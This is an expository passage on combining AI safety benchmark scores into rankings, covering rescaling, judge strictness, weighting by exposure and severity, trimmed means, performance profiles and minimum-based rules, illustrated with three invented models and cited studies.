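Min–max scaling also makes each point count for more on benchmarks where the models' scores are close together. Among the three invented models with eight safe scores each, scores span 9 points on harmful requests and 45 on weapons help, so one point on the first counts as much as five on the second. Model B's 90% refusal rate on harmful requests and Model A's 40% refusal rate on weapons help both become 0, because each is the lowest score on its benchmark. Model A's lead over Model B grows from 88.1 against 87.5 on plain averages to 0.63 against 0.25 after scaling. If every model scored between 98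 and 99 on some benchmark, min–max scaling would stretch those differences, which might be random noise, to the full range from 0 to 1.

An evaluator can keep a model's scaled score from depending on other models by choosing fixed anchors in advance. The lower anchor might be the score of a model with no safety training, and the upper anchor the score a regulator considers good enough. The formula is the same as for min–max scaling, with the anchors replacing the lowest and highest scores. With anchors of 0 and 100 on both tests, P ranks above Q whether or not S is included. Old results also stay valid when new models appear, whereas min–max scores may need recalculating whenever new data arrive, according to the OECD handbook.

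The choice of anchors can still decide the result. If the first test keeps anchors of 0 and 100 but the second uses 50 and 80, Q leads P by 0.77 to 0.62. Fixed anchors are still better in one respect, because someone has to choose them openly and can give a reason, whereas otherwise they depend on which models are in the table.

Another approach is to sort scores into bands with fixed boundaries. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) converts each benchmark's result to a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). An agent that takes unsafe actions at least 20% of the time gets a 0 for safety. Bands are easy to read, but they hide differences within a band and exaggerate differences at its edges, so agents with unsafe-action rates of 19.9% and 20% can fall in different bands. Averaging the bands would also bring back the problem with ordinal ratings.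 The framework instead reports eight dimensions separately, partly so that strong performance elsewhere cannot hide poor safety.

### How the judge affects the scale

Two benchmarks can both report percentages and still differ greatly in what they count as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied how much this matters in five benchmarks whose harm categories all draw on AI companies' usage policies. They separated each benchmark's prompts from its judge, meaning the grading model along with its instructions, rubric and cutoff. Then they collected responses from 13 open models to all five sets of prompts and had all five judges grade every response, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and judge.

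Five judges disagreed about how many responses to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, were unsafe. The benchmark's own judge rated 97% of them unsafe, and the other four gave 45%, 35%, 29% and 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions judge treats almost any answer as unsafe, while the JailbreakBench judge, which gave 12%, checks for specific harmful details.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared the effects of changing the judge and changing the prompts. The share of responses rated unsafe had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across judges when the prompts were fixed, and 0.099 across sets of prompts when the judge was fixed. That suggests the judge matters more, but the evidence is fairly weak. Changing the judge had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison "suggestive."

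If one judge were stricter than another by the same amount for every model, rankings would not change and normalization could remove the difference. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that this assumption holds better for some models than for others. They left out the ForbiddenQuestions judge, since it barely distinguishes between models, and ranked the 13 models under each remaining combination. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. The order in the middle was much less stable, and a model trained for finance moved across nine positions.

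This matters because buyers and regulators are more likely to be comparing models near each other in the ranking. They rarely need a benchmark to know that a model with its refusals removed is unsafe. All 13 models were open and the basic ones were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the leading companies' models might behave differently.

The judges disagreed mostly on certain subjects. Rankings from different benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts behind the largest disagreements, they found that many were borderline, such as questions about how a data breach can expose private information. Some judges penalized any substantial explanation, while others looked for step-by-step help.

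*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a benchmark about risks specific to Korean culture, shows why a single correction for a judge's strictness may not work. Two language models judged the responses of 12 models to its two sets of prompts. GPT-5 nano was stricter than Qwen3-235B on one set, counting 33.1% of attacks as successful against 24.0%, but more lenient on the other, at 21.4% against 23.3%. The most and least vulnerable models were the same under either judge, which fits the finding that rankings are most stable at the extremes.

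Evaluators with access to the model's responses can have one judge grade all of them. This makes the scores more comparable, although that judge's mistakes then affect every score. Evaluators who have only the published scores should at least find out what each judge counted as unsafe before adding the scores up.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 100%. The OECD handbook points out that the weights in such a total are trade-offs between scores rather than measures of importance. If help with weapons has a weight of 20% and privacy has 10%, a model can make up for losing one point on weapons by gaining two points on privacy. Someone who considers weapons twice as important as privacy may not have meant to accept that trade.

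The invented models show what this means in practice. Suppose an evaluator varies the weight on weapons help and divides the rest equally among the other seven benchmarks:

| Weight on weapons help | Value of one weapons point, in points on any other benchmark | Model with the highest weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5.3% | less than 0.39 | A |
| 5.3% to 41.7% | 0.39 to 5 | C |
| Above 41.7% | more than 5 | B |

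The boundaries follow from the exchange rates. Model A is ahead of Model C by a total of 15 points on the other seven benchmarks but 38 points behind on weapons, so A wins only if a weapons point is worth less than 15/38, or about 0.39, of a point elsewhere. Model C is 35 points ahead of Model B on those seven benchmarks but 7 points behind on weapons, so B wins if a weapons point is worth more than five points elsewhere.

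Stating the choice as a trade-off makes it easier to discuss. Few people have a firm opinion about whether weapons should count for 30% or 45%, but they can consider whether they would let a model help with weapons on one more item in a hundred in return for five fewer privacy failures. The table also shows which disagreements about weights would change the choice. An evaluator who prefers a weight of 10% and one who prefers 35% would both choose C.

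Equal weighting is a value judgment too, and the handbook notes that it can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement about the weights. One alternative it discusses is to derive the weights from correlations between the indicators, but such weights correct for overlap and don't measure how much each indicator matters. They can also vary with the statistical method. In the handbook's example, an index of countries' technological achievement, university enrollment gets a weight of 16% under one method and 2% under another.

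The "benefit of the doubt" method gives each country the weights that give it the highest score. In the same example, Finland, Sweden and the United States all get the top score. The three invented models would too, because A is best at resisting prompt injection, B at refusing to help with weapons and C at honesty. The method may be useful for finding models that wouldn't come out on top under any weights, but it doesn't help choose among these three.

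Evaluators can also ask a group of experts to divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. This makes the judgment explicit and shows how much the experts disagree. According to the handbook, the method works best with no more than 10 or 12 indicators, because people find it hard to divide points among more. An evaluator with dozens of benchmarks would have to group them by hazard first.

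### Duplicates and benchmarks of different sizes

Duplicates that nobody has merged change the weights without anyone intending it. Suppose someone adds two exact copies of the prompt-injection benchmark to the invented table and takes a plain average of all ten scores:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the original eight scores | 88.1 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Average after adding two copies | 89.7 | 87.4 | 87.8 |

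The new weights move Model A from second place to first, although they add no information about any of the models. Model C loses its lead because its worst benchmark, prompt injection, now makes up 30% of the total instead of 12.5%.

Highly correlated measures are not always duplicates. The OECD handbook describes an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, in which the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88. One could still reasonably argue that both deserve full weight.

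When benchmarks differ in size, giving every benchmark equal weight can produce different results from giving every item equal weight. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards, which are models that read records of what AI agents did and flag unsafe behavior. They used six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 records each and gave every benchmark equal weight. GLM-5.1, a large general-purpose model, scored 81.1, ahead of AgentDoG-4B, a small specialized safeguard, at 79.7. Weighting the same scores by the number of records puts AgentDoG-4B ahead, by 84.3 to 82.4.

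The reversal comes mainly from AgentHazard, which has 36% of all the records and on which AgentDoG-4B did much better. Every record in AgentHazard is unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect score, which is a good reason not to let this benchmark dominate the total. Equal weight per benchmark is also odd, because one record in the smallest benchmark then counts about nine times as much as one in AgentHazard. More records make a benchmark's score more precise, but they don't make the hazard it tests more important.

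The mix of items within a benchmark also acts as a set of weights. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a benchmark with mostly safe items favors permissive models, while one with mostly unsafe items favors cautious ones. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, and a permissive model refuses 80% and 2%. If 90% of the items are harmful, the cautious model responds correctly to 95.2% of them all and the permissive model to 81.8%. If only 10% are harmful, the figures are 72.8% and 96.2%.

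### Weighting by exposure and severity

An evaluator can base weights on an estimate of the harm that failures would cause in use, rather than on intuition. That harm depends on how often the model fails, how often people make the relevant kind of request (exposure), and how bad each failure is (severity). Few benchmarks measure more than the failure rate. In the review by Yu and colleagues, only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity give a principled reason for their grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

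Yu and colleagues propose an adjustment for exposure:

harmful answers per request = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests in that category

They illustrate it with refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 and shares from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. The following table shows their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, next to the results of applying the formula to them:

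| Category | Refusal rate | Share of requests | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests, as printed | By the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1.2 | 9.0 |

Violence is the larger exposure in the printed results, but the formula gives a higher figure for sexual content. A fuller table in the paper's appendix lists refusal rates of 84.8% for violence and 80.6% for sexual content, which give 1.2 and 11.5 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. In the shorter table, the two categories' refusal rates and results seem to be swapped, but not their shares of requests. Sexual content is the much larger exposure with either set of refusal rates. The mistake does not affect the method, but anyone setting priorities from the printed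 column would wrongly put violence first.

Yu and colleagues write that their adjustment preserves the ranking of models. That is true within a single category, because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. It need not be true of a total across categories, as two other models in the appendix show:

| | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, self-harm | 97.8% | 90.0% |
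| Refusal rate, hate and toxicity | 91.0% | 82.2% |
| Refusal rate, sexual content | 68.8% | 80.2% |
| Refusal rate, violence and extremism | 82.8% | 79.3% |
| Average refusal rate | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | 20.0 | 13.7 |

Claude 3 Opus is ahead on three of the four categories and on the average, but Llama 3 8B would give about a third fewer harmful answers. Sexual content accounts for 86% of the requests in these categories and self-harm for less than 1%, so the exposure-weighted total mostly measures how models handle sexual content.

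That may be the right way to count harmful answers, but few people would consider them all equally harmful, and weighting them by severity can reverse the order again. If the other three categories are equally severe, Claude 3 Opus comes out safer once a harmful answer about self-harm is counted as at least 163 times as bad as one involving sexual content. The benchmark data can't determine whether that ratio is reasonable. Some people would find it absurd, while others would accept it if the answer might contribute to a suicide.

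The exposure estimates are uncertain too. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat's users may not be typical. A coding assistant or a homework helper would receive a very different mix of requests. An evaluator with records from the product itself should use them instead of WildChat.

Exposure can also depend on a product's popularity, which is relevant to some decisions but not others. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues examined how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The researchers nevertheless estimated the total potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol to be about 14 times as large, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A public health agency deciding which company to talk to first should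 take the difference in use into account, but a school choosing between the two models should not.

To grade severity in that test, Yu and colleagues started from an existing clinical scale with levels from 0 to 3. They asked experts to assign a value to each level instead of assuming that the steps were equal, and the experts chose 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Ten cases at level 1 therefore count as much as one case at level 3, whereas on the original scale three would have been enough. This is one way to make an ordinal scale suitable for averaging, though the result depends on the quality of the experts' judgment.

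Money is another common unit. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures by GPT-4 Turbo might cost a platform that handles about 3.65 million requests a year. They assumed that 1% of requests are relevant attacks, that 0.6% of those succeed, that 0.2% of the resulting infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives about $14,000 a year. This is a rough illustration, partly because the 1% covers jailbreak attempts of every kind.

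Even for copyright, where courts record what they award, the severity figure is very uncertain. The researchers' low and high values for an award are $345 and $2.9 million, which would make the annual cost about $150 or $1.3 million. For help with weapons, there is no comparable record of how often a harmful answer leads to an attack or how much damage follows. A weight based on exposure and severity would multiply a very small probability by a very large loss, both poorly known, so two careful evaluators could easily choose weights that differ a thousandfold.

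## Averages, interquartile means and performance profiles

Once the scores are on a common scale, an evaluator needs a rule for combining them into one result. The simplest is the mean, or average. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developers averaged normalized scores within categories, one of which was safety, and then averaged the category scores. They used the result to compare versions of the model and as a target to improve on.

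In a mean, each point gained on one benchmark offsets a point lost on another. Among the three invented models, Model A beats Model B by 88.1 to 87.5 despite scoring only 40 on weapons help. It is 45 points behind Model B on that benchmark but a total of 50 points ahead on the other seven.

### Four summaries of the same scores

Three other summaries treat extreme scores differently. For a model with scores x₁ to xₙ on n benchmarks, all with equal weight, the four definitions are:

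- The mean is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.
- The median is the middle score after sorting, or the average of the two middle scores if n is even.
- The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. If n is divisible by four and the scores run from lowest to highest, it is (2/n) × (the sum of the scores from position n/4 + 1 to position 3n/4).
- The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target γ (gamma), or (1/n) × Σ max(γ − xᵢ, 0). Lower is better, and points above the target earn nothing.

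| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.1 | 87.5 | 91.0 | C |
| Median | 94.5 | 87.5 | 99.0 | C |
| Interquartile mean | 94.5 | 87.5 | 94.25 | A |
| Optimality gap, target 90 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 4.6 | B |

Each of the three models comes first under at least one of these rules. Model A wins on the interquartile mean because that rule discards its weapons score. Its scores, from lowest to highest, are 40, 92, 93, 94, 95, 96, 97 and 98. Dropping the two lowest and two highest leaves 93, 94, 95 and 96, which average 94.5. Any weapons score from 0 to 93 would give the same average, so Model A could help with every weapons request in the benchmark and still come first.

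The interquartile mean also drops Model C's two lowest scores, 75 on prompt injection and 78 on weapons. But it includes the model's third low score, 80 on harmful agent tasks, which lowers the result to 94.25. With eight benchmarks, the interquartile mean leaves out a model's two worst results but counts a third bad one.

The optimality gap favors Model B, which falls slightly short of 90 on most benchmarks but never by more than 5 points. This result depends on the target. Model B has the smallest gap for targets from just above 75 to about 93, and Model C has the smallest for higher ones. If the target is 100, the gap is 100 minus the mean. An evaluator should therefore choose the target in advance, as with the fixed anchors for rescaling.

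### Why researchers started trimming

The interquartile mean, also called the 25% trimmed mean, is an old statistical tool. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed using it to compare methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Researchers often tested these methods on Atari video games and rescaled the scores so that random play got 0 and an average human got 1.

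A few games could dominate the mean on this scale. For example, two methods scored above 50 on James Bond. In a suite of 55 games, one score of 50 adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as reaching human level on every game. Many researchers used the median instead, but a method can score zero on almost half the games without changing its median.

Chance was another problem. Training the same program twice can produce quite different players, but training is expensive, so most published results on the Atari 100k benchmark came from only three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five leading methods 100 times on each of the benchmark's 26 games. They then drew small sets of these runs to see how much a published result might have owed to luck.

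Many of the published medians were far too high or too low. A method called DER was probably better than one called OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. Sometimes the testing procedure caused the error. The developers of a method called CURL had reported its best result from ten tests during training, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jordan, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) had already attributed the field's inconsistent results to flawed ways of measuring performance.

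Reliably detecting a 25% improvement with the median took about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. Agarwal and colleagues found that the interquartile mean could detect the same improvements with far fewer runs. They also recommended publishing a range of plausible values with every summary, calculated with a resampling method called the bootstrap.

Researchers in reinforcement learning still use these tools. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods of learning from recorded data, reporting both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap. On robotics and other continuous-control tasks, a method called ACT came first under both measures, but other methods led on particular groups of tasks. In random draws of 10 of the 57 datasets, a method other than ACT came first under both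 measures about a quarter of the time. Trimming keeps a few extreme scores from distorting a comparison, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of tests.

Definitions of the interquartile mean also differ, and the difference matters for safety scores. *KernelGenBench* (2026), which tests how fast code written by language models runs, defines it as the average of the middle half of the scores, counting boundary scores fractionally where necessary. Omi and colleagues give a formula that keeps every score from the first quartile to the third, inclusive. The two definitions normally give the same result for eight distinct scores. But Model C has five scores of 99, and its third quartile is also 99, so the second formula keeps all five along with the 80. Those six scores average 95.8, which puts Model C ahead of Model A. Such ties are common when many models score close to 100, so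 anyone publishing an interquartile mean should state which formula they used.

### When trimming discards the finding

Discarding the extremes makes sense for a collection of video games. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that some Atari games are nearly trivial and others are nearly impossible without prior knowledge, so neither kind helps much in comparing methods.

Safety scores differ in two ways. They can't go above 100, so nothing like the James Bond scores can inflate the mean. When most of a model's scores are in the 90s, the only possible outliers are low ones, and those are failures. The benchmarks also cover separate hazards. Resisting prompt injection doesn't reduce the harm from helping someone build a weapon, so a low score on weapons may be the most important result in the table.

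Trimming works better on repeated runs of one test, when the differences between runs are noise. Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt-injection benchmark eight times and gets 86, 86, 87, 87, 87, 88, 88 and 31, where the 31 came from a server crash. The mean is 80, but the interquartile mean is 86.75, much closer to the model's usual score.

If the model itself caused the bad run, the same calculation would hide a real danger. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes rare but catastrophic failures by DQN, a well-known learning method, in nearly every environment tested. In a simulated moon landing, some trained agents flew off into space. In another task, a few learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every attempt. An interquartile mean can leave out such runs, but a company about to run an AI agent millions of times needs to know about a failure that occurs in one run out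 of eight.

The choice of average can change a ranking. In *SUN*, Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways for a learning program to explore its surroundings, including several versions of their own method. They measured coverage, the share of the surroundings that the program reached. One version of their method ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. It had collapsed in some runs on the two hardest mazes. On one of these, its average coverage was 0.09, compared with 0.32 for the best version and 0.05 for moving at random. The interquartile mean excluded the collapsed runs, whereas the median was taken over each maze's average, which included them.

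Yang and colleagues think the interquartile mean is working as intended here, because it reports typical performance. The gaps between second and fifth place by median were also small, at about 0.03. Their view is reasonable for someone who can rerun a failed training job, but someone responsible for safety is usually more interested in the collapsed runs.

### Telling a broken test from a dangerous model

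The best argument for trimming across benchmarks is that a low score may come from a broken test. Earlier examples included a judge that rated 97% of responses unsafe and a set of results that may have been reversed. An average that includes such a benchmark is misleading, and an evaluator combining dozens of published scores may not have time to check them all.

Trimming is a poor way to deal with a broken benchmark, because it drops different benchmarks for different models. Model A's interquartile mean covers prompt injection, agent tasks, honesty and keeping to constraints, while Model B's covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, keeping to constraints and privacy. Comparing these two scores therefore compares the models partly on different subjects. The evaluator should remove a benchmark for every model if it is broken, and otherwise keep it for every model.

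Comparing a low score with other models' scores is a quick first check for a faulty benchmark. If even very cautious models do badly, the benchmark's judge or items may be faulty. Models B and C scored 85 and 78 on the weapons benchmark, so Model A's 40 needs an explanation specific to Model A. Model A might have a real weakness, or the judge might have misread an unusual response format.

Adding a second judge can show whether an average depends on the choice of judge. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks for agents, used three language models as judges and treated a score of 8 as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5's work an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.29 and 8.15. An evaluator using only GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the work was below standard. The disagreement doesn't show which judge was right, since the harsher one may have detected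 mistakes that the others missed.

The most direct check is to read some of the failed responses. If Model A's answers contain working instructions for a weapon, its score is valid, however unusual it looks next to the other seven. If they contain only facts from a school textbook, the judge was wrong, and the evaluator can correct it and grade every model again. Evaluators who decide what would count as a broken test before they see the ranking will find it harder to excuse a favorite model.

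An interquartile mean can still be a useful warning when it differs from the mean. Model A's is 6.4 points above its mean, Model C's is 3.25 points above, and Model B's equals its mean. An evaluator with hundreds of results can start with the largest differences. A small difference is less informative, because several fairly high scores can offset a very low one.

### Performance profiles relative to the best model

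A performance profile shows the whole set of scores as a curve instead of reducing it to one number. Dolan and Moré introduced the term in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), where they used the curves to compare solvers, which are programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. When researchers compared average running times instead, a few very hard problems dominated the averages. Researchers also had to leave out every problem that any solver failed on, which was unfair to the more reliable solvers.

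Dolan and Moré instead divided each solver's time on a problem by the best time any solver achieved on it. A ratio of 1 means that the solver was the fastest, and a ratio of 3 means that it took three times as long as the fastest. The profile is then:

ρ(τ) = share of problems on which the solver's ratio is at most τ

The curve's height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and at large τ the curve levels off at the share the solver could solve at all. In a test of four solvers, LOQO was fastest on about 61% of problems, but SNOPT eventually solved the most, more than 90%. The choice between them might depend on whether the user cares more about speed or about reliably getting an answer.

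Performance profiles are still among the most popular tools for comparing optimization software, according to *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026). AlgoPerf, a benchmark of methods for training neural networks, uses the area under a performance profile as its official score. A method gets no credit on a task unless it reaches a set target in time. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) found that one method, Muon, rose from sixth place to first when they relaxed the targets by 12%. Muon had come close to many of the original targets without reaching them.

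Since the best solver sets the standard on each problem, a curve also depends on which solvers are in the comparison. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, give an example with three solvers and five problems. Solver C is within twice the best time on three problems and solver B on only two. After solver A leaves the comparison, B is within twice the best time on all five and C still on three. Gould and Scott found a similar change of order in real data from 207 problems. (Third models can affect many kinds of ranking, as the section on voting rules explains.)

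Ratios cause a further problem with safety results. The natural equivalent of running time is the failure rate, 100 minus the safe score. Model A fails on 60% of weapons items, four times the best model's 15%, and on 8% of privacy items, eight times the best model's 1%. By these ratios, privacy is Model A's worst result and weapons is only its fourth worst. If the best model never fails on a benchmark, calculating the other models' ratios requires dividing by zero.

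### Performance profiles at fixed levels

Agarwal and colleagues use a different kind of profile, which they call a score distribution. It compares each score with a fixed level and not with the best model:

F(τ) = share of scores that are at least τ

(Their own formula counts only scores strictly above τ, which changes the curve only at the exact scores.) A model's curve doesn't move when other models join or leave the comparison. For the invented models it has these heights:

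| Level | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4/8 | 0/8 | 5/8 |
| 90 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| 85 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 5/8 |
| 80 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 6/8 |
| 75 | 7/8 | 8/8 | 8/8 |

Of the three models, Model C leads at the 95 level, Model A at 90, and Model B at 85 and 80. If an evaluator needs a score of at least 80 on every hazard, only Model B qualifies. An evaluator who wants as many scores as possible above 90 would choose Model A. The curves cross because these requirements differ, and an evaluator cannot calculate which one matters.

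A performance profile can show how much a conclusion depends on the pass mark. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ranked AI agents by the share of tasks they passed on all three attempts, with a pass mark of 0.75. It then recalculated the ranking with other pass marks and measured agreement with the original using Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs of agents in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation was at least 0.89 for pass marks between 0.70 and 0.80 but fell to 0.74 at 0.90, where about one pair in eight had switched order.

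If one model's curve is never below another's and is above it somewhere, the first model stochastically dominates the second. For example, a model that scored one point more than Model B on every benchmark would dominate Model B. The dominant model has the higher mean, and its median and interquartile mean can't be lower. It also can't rank lower under any other rule that rewards higher scores and treats all benchmarks alike, so people who disagree about the right rule can still agree on the order. None of the three invented models dominates another. Agarwal and colleagues note that dominance is rare in large benchmarks, where curves often cross several times.

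### What the area under the curve means

The area under a score distribution equals the mean. Each of the eight benchmarks raises the curve by 1/8 at every level up to the model's score on it. Model A's 40 on weapons adds a strip 40 wide and 1/8 high, with an area of 5. Its 98 on harmful requests adds 98/8, or 12.25. Together the eight strips have an area of 705/8, or 88.1, which is Model A's mean. If the benchmarks are weighted unequally, making each strip's height equal to its benchmark's share of the total weight gives the weighted mean.

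The other summaries are areas too. The optimality gap for a target of 90 is the area above the curve and to the left of 90. The interquartile mean is twice the area under the curve between heights of 1/4 and 3/4. Model A's low score on weapons changes the curve only above a height of 7/8, so it doesn't affect the interquartile mean.

Two curves can have the same area under them and still describe very different models. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) studies this within a single benchmark, by asking a model each question in several wordings and plotting how often it succeeds. The same approach works for safety. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of responding safely each time it receives any harmful request, while another always responds safely to 90% of the requests and never to the other 10%. Both have a mean score of 90%. If an attacker can try each request ten times and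 the attempts are independent, the first model will respond safely all ten times to only about 35% of requests, compared with 90% for the second.

So the second model is safer against a persistent attacker, although a developer might find the first more acceptable if each user makes only one attempt. The second model's developer can also easily see which requests to fix.

Averaging repeated runs before drawing a profile can hide the same sort of difference. If a model scores 95 in nine runs of a benchmark and 20 in the tenth, its average is 87.5, and a profile of averages shows one unremarkable result. Agarwal and colleagues recommend counting every run separately, which here would leave a visible step at 20.

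The low end of the curve is sometimes the most useful part. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten AI models with the doctors on a hospital ward. All the models had better average scores for patient safety than the doctors. To measure how often each one made a dangerous mistake, the researchers also counted the cases with a safety score of 1 or 2, which stood for a critical or major risk to the patient. The top six models had such scores in at most 11% of cases, about half the ward's rate. The low end supported the averages here, though it also showed that no model was free of serious risks.

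### What a profile leaves out

A profile doesn't show which hazard a model failed on. If Model A's scores on weapons and privacy were swapped, giving it 92 on weapons and 40 on privacy, its profile, mean, median, interquartile mean and optimality gap would all stay the same, even though a weapons regulator would consider it a much better model.

A model can have a serious weakness even if it stochastically dominates another model. Suppose a model scores 98 on seven benchmarks and 50 on privacy. Its curve is never below Model A's, because its lowest score is higher than Model A's lowest and its other seven are at least as high as Model A's other seven. But Model A scores 92 on privacy, so a hospital choosing a model to handle patient records should prefer Model A.

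*Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) found three models that had nearly the same overall rate of unsafe responses but failed in markedly different categories of harm. In *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested responses to disguised harmful requests in Chinese, the ranking of the models changed from one category to another. A buyer who cared mainly about one category could not have relied on the overall unsafe rate.

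Dolan and Moré count it as an advantage that, with n problems, no single problem can move a profile by more than 1/n at any level. For software tested on hundreds of problems, this prevents one odd result from distorting the comparison. With eight safety benchmarks, helping with every weapons request lowers a model's curve by at most one-eighth, the same maximum as for failing every privacy item.

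Labeling each step of the curve with its benchmark solves part of the problem. With only eight benchmarks, a table of scores is easier to read and leaves nothing out. Profiles are more useful when there are dozens of results for each hazard. An evaluator can then draw a separate curve for each hazard, such as weapons or privacy, so that good results on one don't hide bad results on another.

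## Rules that stop good scores from hiding a bad one

An aggregation rule is compensatory if a good score on one benchmark can make up for a bad score on another. The mean is compensatory, which is why Model A beats Model B despite its bad weapons score. The interquartile mean leaves that score out. Other rules give low scores more influence, and some let a single low score decide the result.

### From the mean to the minimum

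For a model with n scores, x₁ to xₙ, that all have equal weight:

- The geometric mean is (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n).
- The harmonic mean is n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).
- The average of the worst fraction α (alpha) is the mean of the lowest αn scores. With eight benchmarks and α = 1/4, it is the mean of the two lowest.
- The minimum is the lowest score.
- A gate is a minimum that a model must reach on one hazard whatever its other scores are. Models that pass every gate get an ordinary average, and the others get no score.

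| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 88.1 | 87.5 | 91.0 | C |
| Geometric mean | 85.2 | 87.5 | 90.4 | C |
| Harmonic mean | 81.0 | 87.5 | 89.7 | C |
| Average of the worst quarter | 66.0 | 85.5 | 76.5 | B |
| Minimum | 40 | 85 | 75 | B |
| Gate of 75 on weapons help, then mean | fails | 87.5 | 91.0 | C |
| Gate of 80 on weapons help, then mean | fails | 87.5 | fails | B |

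Every rule except the mean puts Model A last or rejects it. The choice between the other two models depends on how much a score in the 70s should count against five scores of 99.

The geometric and harmonic means still let a high score make up for a low one, but a point counts for more on a benchmark where the model's score is lower. Under the arithmetic mean, a point on weapons is always worth one point on privacy. Model A has 40 on weapons and 92 on privacy, so under the geometric mean one weapons point is worth 92/40, or 2.3, privacy points. The harmonic mean squares that ratio, so a weapons point is worth 5.3 privacy points.

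With eight benchmarks, the geometric mean gives fairly weak protection. If Model A scored 100 on every benchmark except weapons, its geometric mean would be 89.2, which is higher than Model B's. Its harmonic mean would be 84.2, still below Model B's.

The geometric mean penalizes scores near zero much more than the arithmetic mean does. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* to combine four signs that a model's mathematical reasoning supports its answer. If three signs score 0.9 and the fourth scores zero, the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68, but the geometric mean is zero. The researchers chose it over the minimum partly because one badly calibrated component could dominate the minimum.

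All these means belong to one family, the power means:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The ordinary mean has p = 1 and the harmonic mean has p = −1. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes very negative. Model C stays ahead of Model B until p falls to about −4.5. An evaluator can choose p to make the rule as severe as they like, but few people have a clear opinion about what p should be.

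The average of the worst fraction of scores is easier to explain. Researchers who train AI models to avoid rare bad outcomes call this average conditional value-at-risk, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average of all outcomes below a chosen percentile. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that the average becomes the worst case as the fraction shrinks toward zero. Among the invented models, B leads if the fraction covers up to five of the eight scores, and C leads if it covers six or more.

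Gains and losses can cancel in a mean, which is one reason to look at the worst fraction. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* describes experiments in which researchers added irrelevant text to questions that models had to answer. The models did better on some questions and worse on others, so their mean accuracy barely changed, even though accuracy on the worst-affected questions fell sharply.

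### What happened when the Human Development Index switched

The best-known case of a change from an arithmetic to a geometric mean is the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare countries. It combines life expectancy (L), schooling (S) and the logarithm of income (Y), each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between fixed limits. In 2010, UNDP changed the formula:

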